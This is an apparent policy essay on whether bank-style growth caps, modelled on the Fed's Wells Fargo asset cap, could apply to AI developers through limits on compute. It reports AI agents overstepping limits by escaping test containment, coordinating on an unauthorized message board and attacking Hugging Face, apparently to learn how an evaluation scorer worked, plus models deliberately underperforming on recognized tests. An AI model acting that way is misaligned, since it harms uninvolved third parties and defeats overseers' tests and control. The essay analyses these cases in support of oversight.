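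Wells Fargo's total assets fell by about 3% in 2018, while its risk density, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets, rose from 64.6% to 65.8%. These figures imply that its risk-weighted assets fell by about 1%, so the density rose because the bank shed safe assets faster than risky ones. Risk.net concluded in *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo* that the bank had become riskier, unlike other large US banks, even though its risk-weighted assets had not grown.

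Risk.net's 2025 analysis found that Wells Fargo's risk density lagged its peers' over the seven years. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which covers only one year. The seven-year finding counts against the worry that the bank would fill its limited space with risky assets, but it doesn't prove that the bank was deliberately cautious. Wells Fargo's lending also grew more slowly than its peers', and loans usually have higher risk weights than cash or government bonds, so the low density may only reflect the loans it could not make.

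### Where the deposits went

The cap caused Wells Fargo to lose deposits worth 2.2% of the total at all banks, according to research by the finance scholars Tianyue Ruan and Siddharth Vij. Vij said the bank kept its household and small retail customers but gave up larger corporate and commercial deposits, many of which went to regional banks.

Ruan and Vij's *Size-Based Regulation and Bank Fragility* (2025) uses the cap to study whether strict regulation of large banks makes smaller banks less safe. The Federal Reserve imposed the cap because of misconduct at Wells Fargo, not because of conditions at the banks that gained deposits. If those banks then became more fragile than similar banks that gained less, the new deposits are a plausible cause. Ruan and Vij conclude that tighter regulation of large banks after the 2008 financial crisis contributed to the weakness in smaller banks that the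 2023 failures exposed. The paper was still under revision for a journal after its September 2025 update, so the estimates may change.

Deposits displaced by the cap plausibly made other banks riskier. Corporate deposits often exceed the insured limit, as did much of the money at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. *Open to All Comers* (2025), a study of deposits that banks receive without seeking them, finds that these inflows make banks more profitable but riskier. When interest rates rise, these banks suffer larger losses and lose more deposits. The study, which is not about Wells Fargo, attributes part of banks' fragility in 2022–2023 to deposits that flowed in during 2020 and 2021. Deposits displaced by the cap were therefore at most one cause of that fragility. Still, a cap may reduce risk at one firm and raise it at others, and a regulator would have to consider this before capping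 an AI developer.

### How much of the repair was due to the cap?

Wells Fargo wanted to be free of the cap, and Marinac said the bank had been "incredibly careful" to get it removed. A penalty that grows with every year of delay gives managers a stronger reason to act than a single fine does. Yet the repair took seven years, perhaps because the cap put too little pressure on a bank that was still earning billions, or perhaps because the damage was extensive and the cap stopped the bank from declaring success too early. Telling which is right would require a comparison with a similar bank that had similar failures but no cap.

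The asset cap was one of several pressures on Wells Fargo. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had both issued orders over the sales practices before the Federal Reserve acted. More orders followed. Regulators closed five consent orders between the start of 2025 and mid-March, according to Reuters' *Wells Fargo takes another step forward as OCC terminates 2021 consent order*. The bank had also changed its chief executive and several directors. Any of these orders or leadership changes could have produced some of the improvements that the Federal Reserve later approved.

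Whether or not the cap helped Wells Fargo fix its controls, it kept the bank from growing much larger while they were poor. It did not make the existing $1.95 trillion business safe. Less than a year before the cap was lifted, Wells Fargo reached an agreement with the OCC over deficiencies in its defenses against money laundering. Regulators still seem to consider asset caps useful. In October 2024, the OCC capped the assets of TD Bank's US retail business at $434 billion after investigations into money laundering.

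### Growth after release

Wells Fargo grew quickly once the cap was gone. Its assets rose by $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, led by securities, trading assets and loans, and passed $2 trillion for the first time, according to Risk.net's *Wells Fargo assets surpass $2trn as cap lift fuels expansion*. They rose by another $85.7 billion in the fourth quarter, to $2.15 trillion. Risk.net's *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs* found that this was the fastest growth among the eight US banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Loans in its corporate and investment banking business grew by 14%, apparently from a year earlier, according to The Daily Upside's *Freed from Asset Cap, Wells Fargo Ramps up Lending*.

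At the end of 2025, Wells Fargo was about 10% larger than eight years earlier. Even its slowest-growing large competitor had expanded by 18.5% by the time the cap was lifted.

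## Does the reason for limiting a weak bank's growth apply to an AI developer?

The reason applies only in part. Outsiders would bear most of the loss from a serious AI accident, as they do from many bank failures, and more training compute tends to make a badly protected developer more dangerous. But regulators have no equivalent of a capital ratio for identifying weak developers, so a growth cap would need another trigger. A freeze would also allow time to fix problems but wouldn't fix them by itself, and it would leave the developer's existing models in use.

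The argument for limiting a weak bank's growth has four premises:

1. Regulators can measure the bank's weakness.
2. Growth makes a weak bank more dangerous.
3. Outsiders bear much of the loss if the bank fails.
4. Slower growth gives the bank time to recover.

In the AI version of the argument, safeguards take the place of capital. Safeguards are the security measures, tests, monitoring and training methods that keep a model from causing harm.

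### AI has no capital ratio

A bank's equity is its assets minus its liabilities, so an examiner can check the figure against the bank's accounts. The accounts may record losses late, but two examiners with the same books should calculate much the same capital ratio. No similar calculation measures a developer's safeguards. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) adapts Basel III, the international bank capital standards, to AI and concedes that there is "no accounting identity to audit".

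Mehta proposes substitutes. One of them counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave, and weights the hours by the testers' independence and their access to the model:

weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1, and access only through ordinary prompts has a weight of 0.2. A thousand hours of testing by fully independent testers therefore counts as 1,000 with full access but 200 with prompts alone. Another metric measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long tasks.

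These metrics are not ready to trigger a legal restriction. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, reports no experiments, and accepts that a heavily tested model is not always a safer one. Developers would also have reason to game the metrics, as banks gamed their risk-based ratios by choosing favorable assumptions for their own risk models. Bank regulators responded by barring banks that use their own models from counting their risk-weighted assets as less than 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. Mehta wants similar standard tables for AI, but someone would first have to work out what to put in them.

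### Four possible triggers

Without a ratio, a regulator would have to rely on a finding or an event. The table compares four candidates.

| Trigger | Objective? | Early? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed audit of the developer's safety framework | Yes, if the framework makes specific promises | Yes, if audits are frequent | No, if the developer writes the framework |
| Security below the level its models require | Fairly, if testers try to break in | Yes | Fairly, if tests are unannounced |
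| Evaluation results | Partly | Yes | No |
| Unreported or repeated incidents | Yes | No | Partly, since victims may also report |

In a safety framework, a developer sets out the tests and safeguards it will apply. An auditor can check whether the developer did what it promised, but penalizing broken promises encourages developers to make vague ones. Mehta notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its framework in 2026 and replaced its earlier commitments to pause with roadmaps and risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, claims that Anthropic also wrote a separate framework to satisfy California law. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. A regulator would at least have to set the minimum content itself.

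As a developer's models become more capable, a regulator could require it to secure them against stronger attackers, from ordinary criminals up to foreign intelligence services. Hired testers could then try to steal a model. A successful attempt is hard to dispute and reveals the weakness before a real thief has succeeded. The developer may still be vulnerable to a more skilled attacker if the testers fail.

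Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Some test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. A high score on these means that the developer needs better safeguards, not that it is weak, so a regulator would have to combine the score with a finding about the developer's safeguards. The tests can also mislead. Mehta cites evidence that some models deliberately do worse on tests they recognize. A serious risk may also appear only under a combination of conditions that testers never try, according to Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and tests unreleased models (iFeng, *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*, 2026, a Chinese summary of a CNBC report).

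Incidents are the most concrete evidence, but they come after the failure. If every reported incident led to a freeze, developers would have a strong reason not to look for incidents or report them. It would be better to freeze a developer that hides an incident, or has reported several of the same kind, than one that promptly reports its first.

### What would have triggered a cap in 2026?

In an attack lasting from July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps.) Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

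The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Anthropic had similar problems. On July 30, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

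A trigger based on incidents would have taken effect late. OpenAI learned of its role only a week after the attack ended, so a law requiring a report within three days would have informed the regulator by July 23. A rule against repeated incidents should have applied to Anthropic at its second breach, sometime between April and July, but only if Anthropic had noticed the breaches as they happened. The same rule would have applied to OpenAI by mid-September at the latest. According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote on September 12 that the company had reported "multiple instances" of its models breaking containment.

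Evaluation results could have triggered a cap on Anthropic earlier. In April, the cybersecurity risks of its Mythos model led the Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve chair to meet with bank chief executives, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. But those risks came from the model's skill, and evidence of skill alone would not have revealed that Anthropic's test environments were misconfigured. The OpenAI case is another reason for caution about test scores, because METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

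A security standard might have been triggered before either company's incidents, depending on what it covered. Standards against theft deal with people breaking in, whereas these incidents involved agents getting out. An inspector who checked whether agents in a test could reach the open internet might have found the weakness in advance, but one who checked only how well the companies guarded their models would have missed it. An audit would have helped only if the auditor examined the test environments instead of the paperwork about them.

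For these incidents, the best early trigger would have been an inspection of containment, with hidden or repeated incidents as a fallback. This is partly hindsight, since the next failure may be of another kind. A regulator could prepare for that as bank law does, with some automatic triggers and a general power to act on unsafe conditions. The Wells Fargo order is a precedent for limiting growth because of poor controls.

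### Bank supervisors as a model

A cap triggered by inspection results requires inspectors with access to the developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes such inspectors and cites bank supervision as a precedent. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each leading AI company with access like an employee's, verify that the company follows its safety practices, and report incidents.

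Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, objects that Amodei's evaluators would lack a bank supervisor's powers. Supervisors can limit a bank's growth or close it, but the evaluators could only investigate and report. According to iFeng, Hill said the evaluators would look much like an internal compliance department if the company also chose them, limited what they saw and could ignore their conclusions.

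In *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, a column published in Arabic, Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes calls for an AI supervision office with teams based at each company. The teams would run stress tests in which a company must show that its staff can override or shut down its AI in an emergency scenario the company hasn't seen in advance. Hughes would move lead examiners to a different company every three years so that they don't grow too close to the one they supervise.

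Two Wharton School professors make a similar case, which the blog post *Experts Everywhere* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) quotes and attacks. They argue that the leading AI companies resemble banks, which are too complex for fixed rules alone and change too fast for one-time approval. *Experts Everywhere* replies that examiners missed basic errors at the banks that failed in 2023, and that the government can't keep AI secrets safe from Chinese spies.

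GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures* (2025) recounts that examiners had spotted risky practices at two of those banks years earlier but acted too late. Research summarized in Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, finds that supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail, and that intervening earlier lowers the insurance fund's costs but tightens credit. For AI, this is a reason to require action after certain findings rather than leave the decision entirely to the supervisor.

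A regulator also has to be independent of both the companies and the politicians. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, given that Amodei's company is ahead in the race he wants to slow. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. The White House recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety center to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Mehta warns that an AI regulator could punish companies that fall out of political favor, and wants courts to be able to review its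 most important decisions. That danger would be greater if a growth cap rested on an official's opinion rather than on a documented breach.

By late November, Amodei was asking for more than observers. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they include safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further, and government authority to block models that fail independent tests. The thresholds are the closest to a growth cap, but they would apply to every leading company, while a growth cap would restrict only one that a regulator had found weak. Mehta's proposed controls include limits on how fast a company may deploy a risky model, but no limit on training compute.

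### Does growth make a weak developer more dangerous?

When a bank grows without adding capital, the same capital has to absorb losses on more assets. Training a larger model can weaken an AI developer's protection in a different way, because the same locks, monitoring and test environments have to contain a more capable model. For example, a test network that contains a model with little skill at hacking may not contain one that can find unknown flaws in software.

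The danger from an AI model doesn't rise in proportion to the compute used to train it. A model trained with 10% more compute may be no harder to contain than the previous one, or it may be the first that can escape. Nobody can calculate this in advance, whereas a bank regulator can calculate how far a bank's capital ratio will fall when it borrows to grow. An AI regulator therefore could not say how much risk a particular limit on compute would prevent.

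Still, greater capability usually makes misaligned agents more dangerous. Amodei argues that a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, meaning as willing to pursue goals their developer did not intend, could do catastrophic damage if they were more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, such a group could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess by the head of a competing company, and the attack itself did little economic harm. But even without an exact forecast, a developer that can't contain its present agents should hesitate to train stronger ones.

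Compute is also only one source of danger. Mehta's remaining metric, effective compute-at-risk, makes this explicit:

compute-at-risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy reflects how freely a model can act, and reach reflects how many users and systems it could affect. Both run from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.4. Multiplying the three gives a score of 6 × 10^25. If the developer then gives the model more tools and more customers, raising autonomy to 0.75 and reach to 0.8, the score triples to 1.8 × 10^26 with no further training. The formula is an untested proposal, but it illustrates a real problem with a freeze on training compute, which would not stop a weak developer from giving its existing models more freedom.

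A cap on training compute growth would also not make models already in use safer. After the summer's incidents, Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI withdraw GPT-6 Astra, its newest model, from public use if it could not guarantee safety. A regulator with the same worry would need power over how developers use their models as well as how they train them.

A bank under a growth cap is in a better position than a developer under one because the bank's ordinary profits can rebuild its equity. Suppose a bank with $3.50 of equity and $100 of assets earns $0.25 a year, pays no dividends and uses its profits to repay debt. After two years it has $4 of equity and is back at the 4% minimum. A capped developer can also keep earning money, but this makes it safer only if it spends the money on fixing its safety problems and the fixes work.

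### Do outsiders bear the loss?

The premise that outsiders bear the losses holds at least as well for AI as it does for banks. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and was attacked anyway. If agents did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, most of the victims would be people and businesses with no connection to the developer.

Banks pay premiums in advance to an insurance fund, which can estimate what it will owe if one of them fails. No comparable fund exists for AI catastrophes, and money can't compensate for loss of life. Mehta adds that a central bank can lend to stop a financial panic, but no one has an equivalent way to contain a dangerous AI system once it has spread. For both reasons, prevention is more valuable than it is in banking.

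Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that the best guarantee of safety is to make developers liable for what they build. Liability would give them a reason to be careful, but a developer can't pay for damage that exceeds what it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion caused $300 billion in damage, it could pay for at most a third, and its shareholders would not have to pay the rest. They would therefore have too little reason to avoid accidents of that size. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want regulation in addition to liability.

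The bank argument also relies on two conditions that don't apply to AI developers. Viral Acharya's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2018), a speech he gave as deputy governor of India's central bank, points out that government guarantees keep borrowing cheap for weak banks. The owners of a nearly insolvent bank also have little left to lose. A developer with poor safeguards, however, may be highly profitable, and no one insures its investors. It takes risks because its rivals are racing too and because outsiders would bear most of the harm. Developers with good safeguards are under the same pressure. The likely harm to outsiders therefore justifies regulating all AI developers, and the case for placing extra restrictions on those with poor safeguards depends on whether they are more likely to cause that harm.

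### Would a freeze give a developer time for repairs?

A freeze would help only if the developer could use the time. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too limited to show the behavior researchers needed to study. He believes today's models are different, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time to improve operations, research how models work inside and how to align them with human values, and do more testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A freeze fits this view well, since the developer could keep studying its current models while training nothing larger.

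Some repairs need hardly any computing power, so a freeze would not hinder them. For example, a developer can disconnect its test environments from the internet, restrict who can copy a model, or hire more security staff. Other repairs need a great deal of computing power. A developer may have to train a model further to stop it from attacking the systems that grade it. Researchers also train models to test new safety methods, and companies use AI to monitor their agents.

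This creates a conflict that banks don't have. A bank can raise new equity without using any of its asset limit. If a growth cap counted all training, safety work and the developer's next product would draw on the same compute allowance, and the developer might well favor the product. If the cap exempted safety work, the developer could relabel ordinary training as safety work, since training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already exempts safety work from its rule barring any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days.

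The bank statute allows a weak bank to grow under an approved recovery plan, and a similar exception could serve as a compromise for AI developers. A capped developer could list the training runs it needs for repairs, with the compute for each, and the regulator could approve them individually. Because AI developers have no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio to track recovery, inspectors would have to repeat the test the developer had failed.

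## Which compute would be limited, and how fast could it grow?

A growth cap should probably count the total compute a developer and its affiliates use for research and training over four quarters. A narrower count would miss much of the work that makes models more capable, and a broader one would restrict the developer's service to customers. The permitted growth rate matters as much as the count. If rivals' compute kept growing fivefold a year, a developer that started level with them would have a twenty-fifth as much after a two-year freeze.

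### Four ways to count

Counted compute is the compute that a growth cap measures and limits. Developers use compute for much more than training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) also lists running research experiments, generating synthetic data, serving customers, and using models in-house for research and monitoring. The table shows how four possible counts would treat the hardest cases.

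| Counted compute | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Failed runs | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single training run | Only if the rule adds later stages to the original run | Usually not | Rarely | Rarely |
| All training in a quarter | Yes | Only if the rule says so | Yes | Only when it trains a model |
| All research and training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless exempt |
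| All compute the company controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A limit on the largest run targets the models most likely to have new abilities, but a developer could train any number of models just below it. Small models can also be very capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length, could outperform many of the leading models of 2024 in math and programming. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

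A developer might also split one long run into stages and call each a separate run. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), a forum post that proposes a worldwide limit, prevents this by defining a model's total to include the compute used to train any earlier model it was built from. If a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP is fine-tuned with another 10^26, its total is 4 × 10^26.

Counting all training in a quarter would include the smaller models, but the regulator would have to define training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether compute spent on synthetic data should count, and whether a run that fails and restarts from an earlier point should count twice. These questions matter more under a freeze than under a threshold, because a developer would look for useful work that the definition left out. It could have an existing model write and check millions of solved programming problems,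 which involves no training, and then train on them to get a better model from the same amount of counted compute.

Most of these questions disappear if the cap counts all compute used for research and training. Synthetic data, failed runs and experiments would all count as research, so the regulator wouldn't have to assign them to particular models. It would only have to separate the compute used to serve outside customers from everything else.

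Company accounts already come close to making that distinction. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). It spent $2.38 billion, or 27%, on serving paying customers and at most another $640 million on free access. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use, almost five times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and does not publish how much goes to training alone.

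The line between customer use and research has weaknesses too. Internal use includes routine office work, which would count toward the cap although it adds little risk. A developer could also pass research off as customer use, for example by having a friendly company generate training data with the developer's models and send it back. And if future models keep learning while customers use them, serving customers will also train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this last problem, which no definition fully solves.

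The remaining option is to count all compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests counting all compute used to develop and deploy a model when deciding whether frontier rules apply to it, because models can also improve by using more computation on each question. It concedes that this would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, since regulators would have to learn what the compute was for. A cap on a company's total compute would avoid that problem, because the regulator could count the company's chips without knowing how they were used.

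However, a cap on total compute would not limit how the developer used its chips. If Anthropic moved all the compute that serves its customers into research, its research compute could rise by up to half without changing the total. Asset caps on banks have the same weakness, since a capped bank can replace government bonds with risky loans.

A cap on total compute would also be very expensive for the developer. Tom's Hardware puts the total value of Anthropic's contracts for future computing capacity at roughly $800 billion, and Anthropic can't easily cancel most of them. If all its compute were frozen, it would have to pay for chips it couldn't use. If the freeze covered only research and training, Anthropic could use the new chips to serve customers, and it says customer demand exceeds its supply.

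### Why the limit should apply to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI safety law should cover large developers instead of individual models. Their sample rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. They do not propose a cap on compute growth, but several of their reasons apply to one.

Developers constantly adjust and combine models, so it is hard to say when one model ends and another begins. Companies change more slowly. Some dangers also come from a company's practices, such as poor vetting of employees or careless handling of secret training methods, and have little to do with any one model. A growth cap would depend on a finding about such practices. If a developer's test environments can't contain its agents, every model it tests there is a problem. If the limit covered only one named model, the developer could put the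 same compute into the next one.

A regulator that caps each company must still decide what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on spending, partly because compute is hard to define. A cap could also be based on spending, which accountants could check more easily than FLOP. But a limit in FLOP would avoid two problems with a spending cap. Chips improve every year, so a developer could buy more compute each year on a fixed budget. Prices also vary between contracts, so a developer could get more compute for the same money by negotiating a discount.

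A company could try to escape the cap by moving its research into a new subsidiary. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the law already has ways to deal with this, including tests of common control in banking regulation. They expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. The Wells Fargo order covered the parent company and its subsidiaries.

The rule should count the compute a company uses, whether or not it owns the chips. Anthropic rents much of its capacity from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A cap that covered only the chips Anthropic owned would miss most of the company's work, while a cap on every chip Google owned would restrict Anthropic as well as Google. The count should also include work that contractors do for the developer, or the developer could pay another company to train its next model.

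### The formula and the growth rate

A growth cap can be written as

C(t) ≤ C(0) × g^t

where C(0) is the developer's counted compute in the base year, t is the number of years since then, C(t) is its counted compute in year t, and g is the most that the compute may multiply by in a year. A freeze has g = 1.

Suppose a developer and its rivals each use 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the base year, and the rivals' compute use then grows fivefold a year. Each rival would use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP after one year and 1.25 × 10^28 after two. The table shows the most compute the capped developer could use, and how many times as much each rival would use.

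| Limit | Developer after one year | Rival's multiple | Developer after two years | Rival's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze (g = 1) | 5 × 10^26 | 5 | 5 × 10^26 | 25 |
| g = 1.6 | 8 × 10^26 | 3.1 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 9.8 |
| g = 2.5 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 2 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 4 |

After one year at g = 1.6, the developer has as much compute as its rivals had about eight and a half months earlier. At g = 2.5, it is about five months behind. Each further year adds the same delay. These figures cover only physical compute, and better training methods could narrow the gap in what the models can do.

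Each of the three rates has some basis. A freeze copies the bank rule. A rate of 1.6 is roughly Nardo's proposal for the whole world. A rate of 2.5 matches Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the combined computing power of newly sold AI chips, so a developer growing at that limit would keep the same share of the world's new computing power.

The regulator can't calculate the right growth rate from the risk, because danger doesn't rise in proportion to compute. A freeze is easiest to defend after a serious finding. Higher rates would suit a milder finding, or a developer that has fixed most of its problems.

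### The base and the averaging period

A developer that expected to fail an inspection could run extra training beforehand to raise its base. Nardo addressed a similar problem with the worldwide limit by fixing the base at January 1, 2022. If the base were the level on the day of an agreement, countries and companies that wanted a looser limit would have a reason to delay the agreement. For a single developer, the base year could end on the last day of the quarter before the regulator announced its inspection.

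A growth cap based on a developer's own past compute adjusts to the developer's size, which avoids one problem with fixed thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of training compute, so the same threshold can be strict for one developer and loose for another. But a growth cap would not stop a developer from moving compute from, say, video models to language models, which may be more dangerous.

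The averaging period matters because large runs are rare. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the few companies that can carry out frontier training runs do so only once or twice a year. Suppose a developer uses 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP for routine work each quarter and another 3 × 10^26 for one large run in the third quarter. Its total is then 3.5 × 10^26 in the third quarter, 0.5 × 10^26 in each of the others, and 5 × 10^26 for the year.

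If the regulator bases the cap on a quiet quarter, the developer may use only 2 × 10^26 a year, a cut of 60%, while basing it on the busy quarter would allow 14 × 10^26, nearly three times as much as before. Copying the bank statute exactly would be worse, because each quarter's limit would be the previous quarter's total, and after one quiet quarter the developer could never do a large run again.

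A rolling four-quarter total, compared with a fixed annual base, solves most of this. The developer could use 0.5 × 10^26 in each of the next two quarters. In the third, last year's large run would drop out of the total and make room for another of the same size. The regulator would need to count operations when the chips perform them, not when a run finishes. Otherwise, a developer could start a huge run and report nothing until the following year.

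The rolling total leaves one loophole. If the developer did no counted work for two quarters, it could use 4.5 × 10^26 operations in the third and put them all into one run, 50% larger than its previous largest. The cap should therefore also limit the size of any single run, and that limit should grow at the same rate g.

An annual base is also stricter than it looks. A developer whose compute use grows steadily fivefold over a year ends the year working at about twice its average pace for that year. Limiting the developer to the past year's total would therefore force it to cut its current pace roughly in half. A regulator that wanted only to stop further growth could allow about twice the base in the first year and hold the total there afterwards. Using the last quarter as the base would require a cut of only about 18%, but would bring back the problem of irregular runs.

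### Limits proposed for all developers

The closest existing proposals would apply to every developer, or at least to every leading one. Nardo wanted to limit the growth of training runs worldwide to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 to 2050, which is about 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Runs grew at about that rate before the deep learning boom of the 2010s. Nardo thought faster growth would bring little benefit, because the economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a system like ChatGPT. Nardo compared the target to the climate movement's 2°C limit, which people can support for different reasons.

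The ceiling started at 10^24 FLOP in 2022, so it was already out of date when Nardo proposed it. GPT-4, released in March 2023 and trained with an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would not have been allowed until March 2029. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, would not be allowed until mid-2035. One commenter objected that developers without a model like GPT-4 would have second-class status for years, and argued that the limit should start from the current level.

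Another reader replied that the limit should grow slightly faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Otherwise, unused computing power would pile up, and someone could suddenly use it to train a far more capable model. The reader then accepted that doubling every 18 months meets this condition. But Moore's law doesn't account for growth in the number of chips. If the total computing power of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and training runs grow 1.6-fold, the annual equivalent of doubling every 18 months, the ratio between them still rises by more than half every year.

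Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with a fixed global ceiling. Countries would ban developing AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Miotti and Wasil argue that human-level AI should wait until the world is confident of controlling it, and that a race between countries or companies makes a catastrophe more likely. The countries would review the ceiling every year, since dangerous systems will probably need less compute as methods improve. If the developer in the table uses its compute on one model, it is already at 500 times this ceiling, so the treaty would end its frontier training.

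*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 plan by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, would instead set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. Each leading US company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The company could still earn money, and safety research would get far more compute than it does now.

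To prevent evasion, the plan would give auditors extensive access to check that customer use was real. Companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, which would prevent the trick with the friendly company described earlier. A company could still generate training data before the rule began and store it for later.

Unlike a growth cap, a minimum share causes a large drop in compute for capability research at first, and then lets it grow again along with the company. Suppose a company has been using half its compute for capability research and must cut this to 5%. If its total compute doubles every six months, that 5% will equal the old amount in about 20 months. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute recently grew at about this pace.

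Gan, an economist, also models what happens when a company halves the share of its compute that goes to capability research. AI progress that would have taken 18 months takes about 22, or over 25 if the company's compute isn't growing. The exact delays are uncertain because Gan assumes that halving research compute slows progress by only about 30%. But a growing supply of chips would weaken any limit set as a share of compute, while a limit set in FLOP would not change.

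### What changes when only one developer is capped

Under a worldwide limit, a developer keeps its position relative to rivals. At g = 1.6, every developer in the example would have 8 × 10^26 FLOP after a year. If the regulator caps only one of them, its rivals would have about three times as much. The cap is then a penalty as well as a safety measure, which gives the developer a stronger reason to fix its problems, but also to cheat or to fight the finding in court.

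Officials could also use a cap on one developer to punish a company they dislike. The AI Futures Project likes compute limits partly because they would apply to all leading companies equally, which would prevent this. For a cap on one developer, the law should fix the formula so that officials can't choose a different base or rate for each company.

Unused chips can make a pause harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between two rival countries. As their compute grows during the pause, a country that secretly breaks the agreement can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one example, the agreement can last only about 19 months.

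A capped developer would also keep receiving chips, unless the cap covered all compute. If its supply grew fourfold in a year, a training run that took 12 weeks at the start of the freeze would take three weeks a year later. The regulator would have to check more often as the freeze went on, because a forbidden run could start and finish between two quarterly reports.

When a one-year freeze ended, the same developer could jump from 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year. Its rivals would already be at 2.5 × 10^27, so the jump wouldn't advance the frontier as it might after a worldwide pause. But compute would still suddenly quadruple at a company that had only just repaired its safeguards. Raising g to 2.5 for the first year after the freeze would make the return more gradual.

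### An exception for repairs

Some repairs need a lot of compute, so a freeze should include an exception like the one in the bank statute for a weak bank with an accepted recovery plan. The exception might read as follows.

A capped developer may exceed its limit in a quarter if:

1. the regulator has accepted its plan for repairing the safeguards that failed;
2. it uses the extra compute only for work listed in the plan, up to the amount of FLOP stated for each item;
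3. its results on the test it failed have improved measurably since the previous quarter, fast enough for it to pass by the date in the plan; and
4. it publishes the results of the extra work, except for details that the regulator agrees would help attackers.

All four conditions would have to hold. In the first quarter, when there is no progress to measure yet, the accepted plan would have to be enough.

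The publication rule adapts an idea from the AI Futures Project, which doubts that regulators can reliably tell safety research from capability research. If a company has to publish what it learns, it pays for the research while its competitors share the benefit, so it has little reason to disguise capability research as safety work. But researchers might avoid using the company's best models and code in their experiments, because publication could reveal trade secrets. The results would then be less useful for repairing those models.

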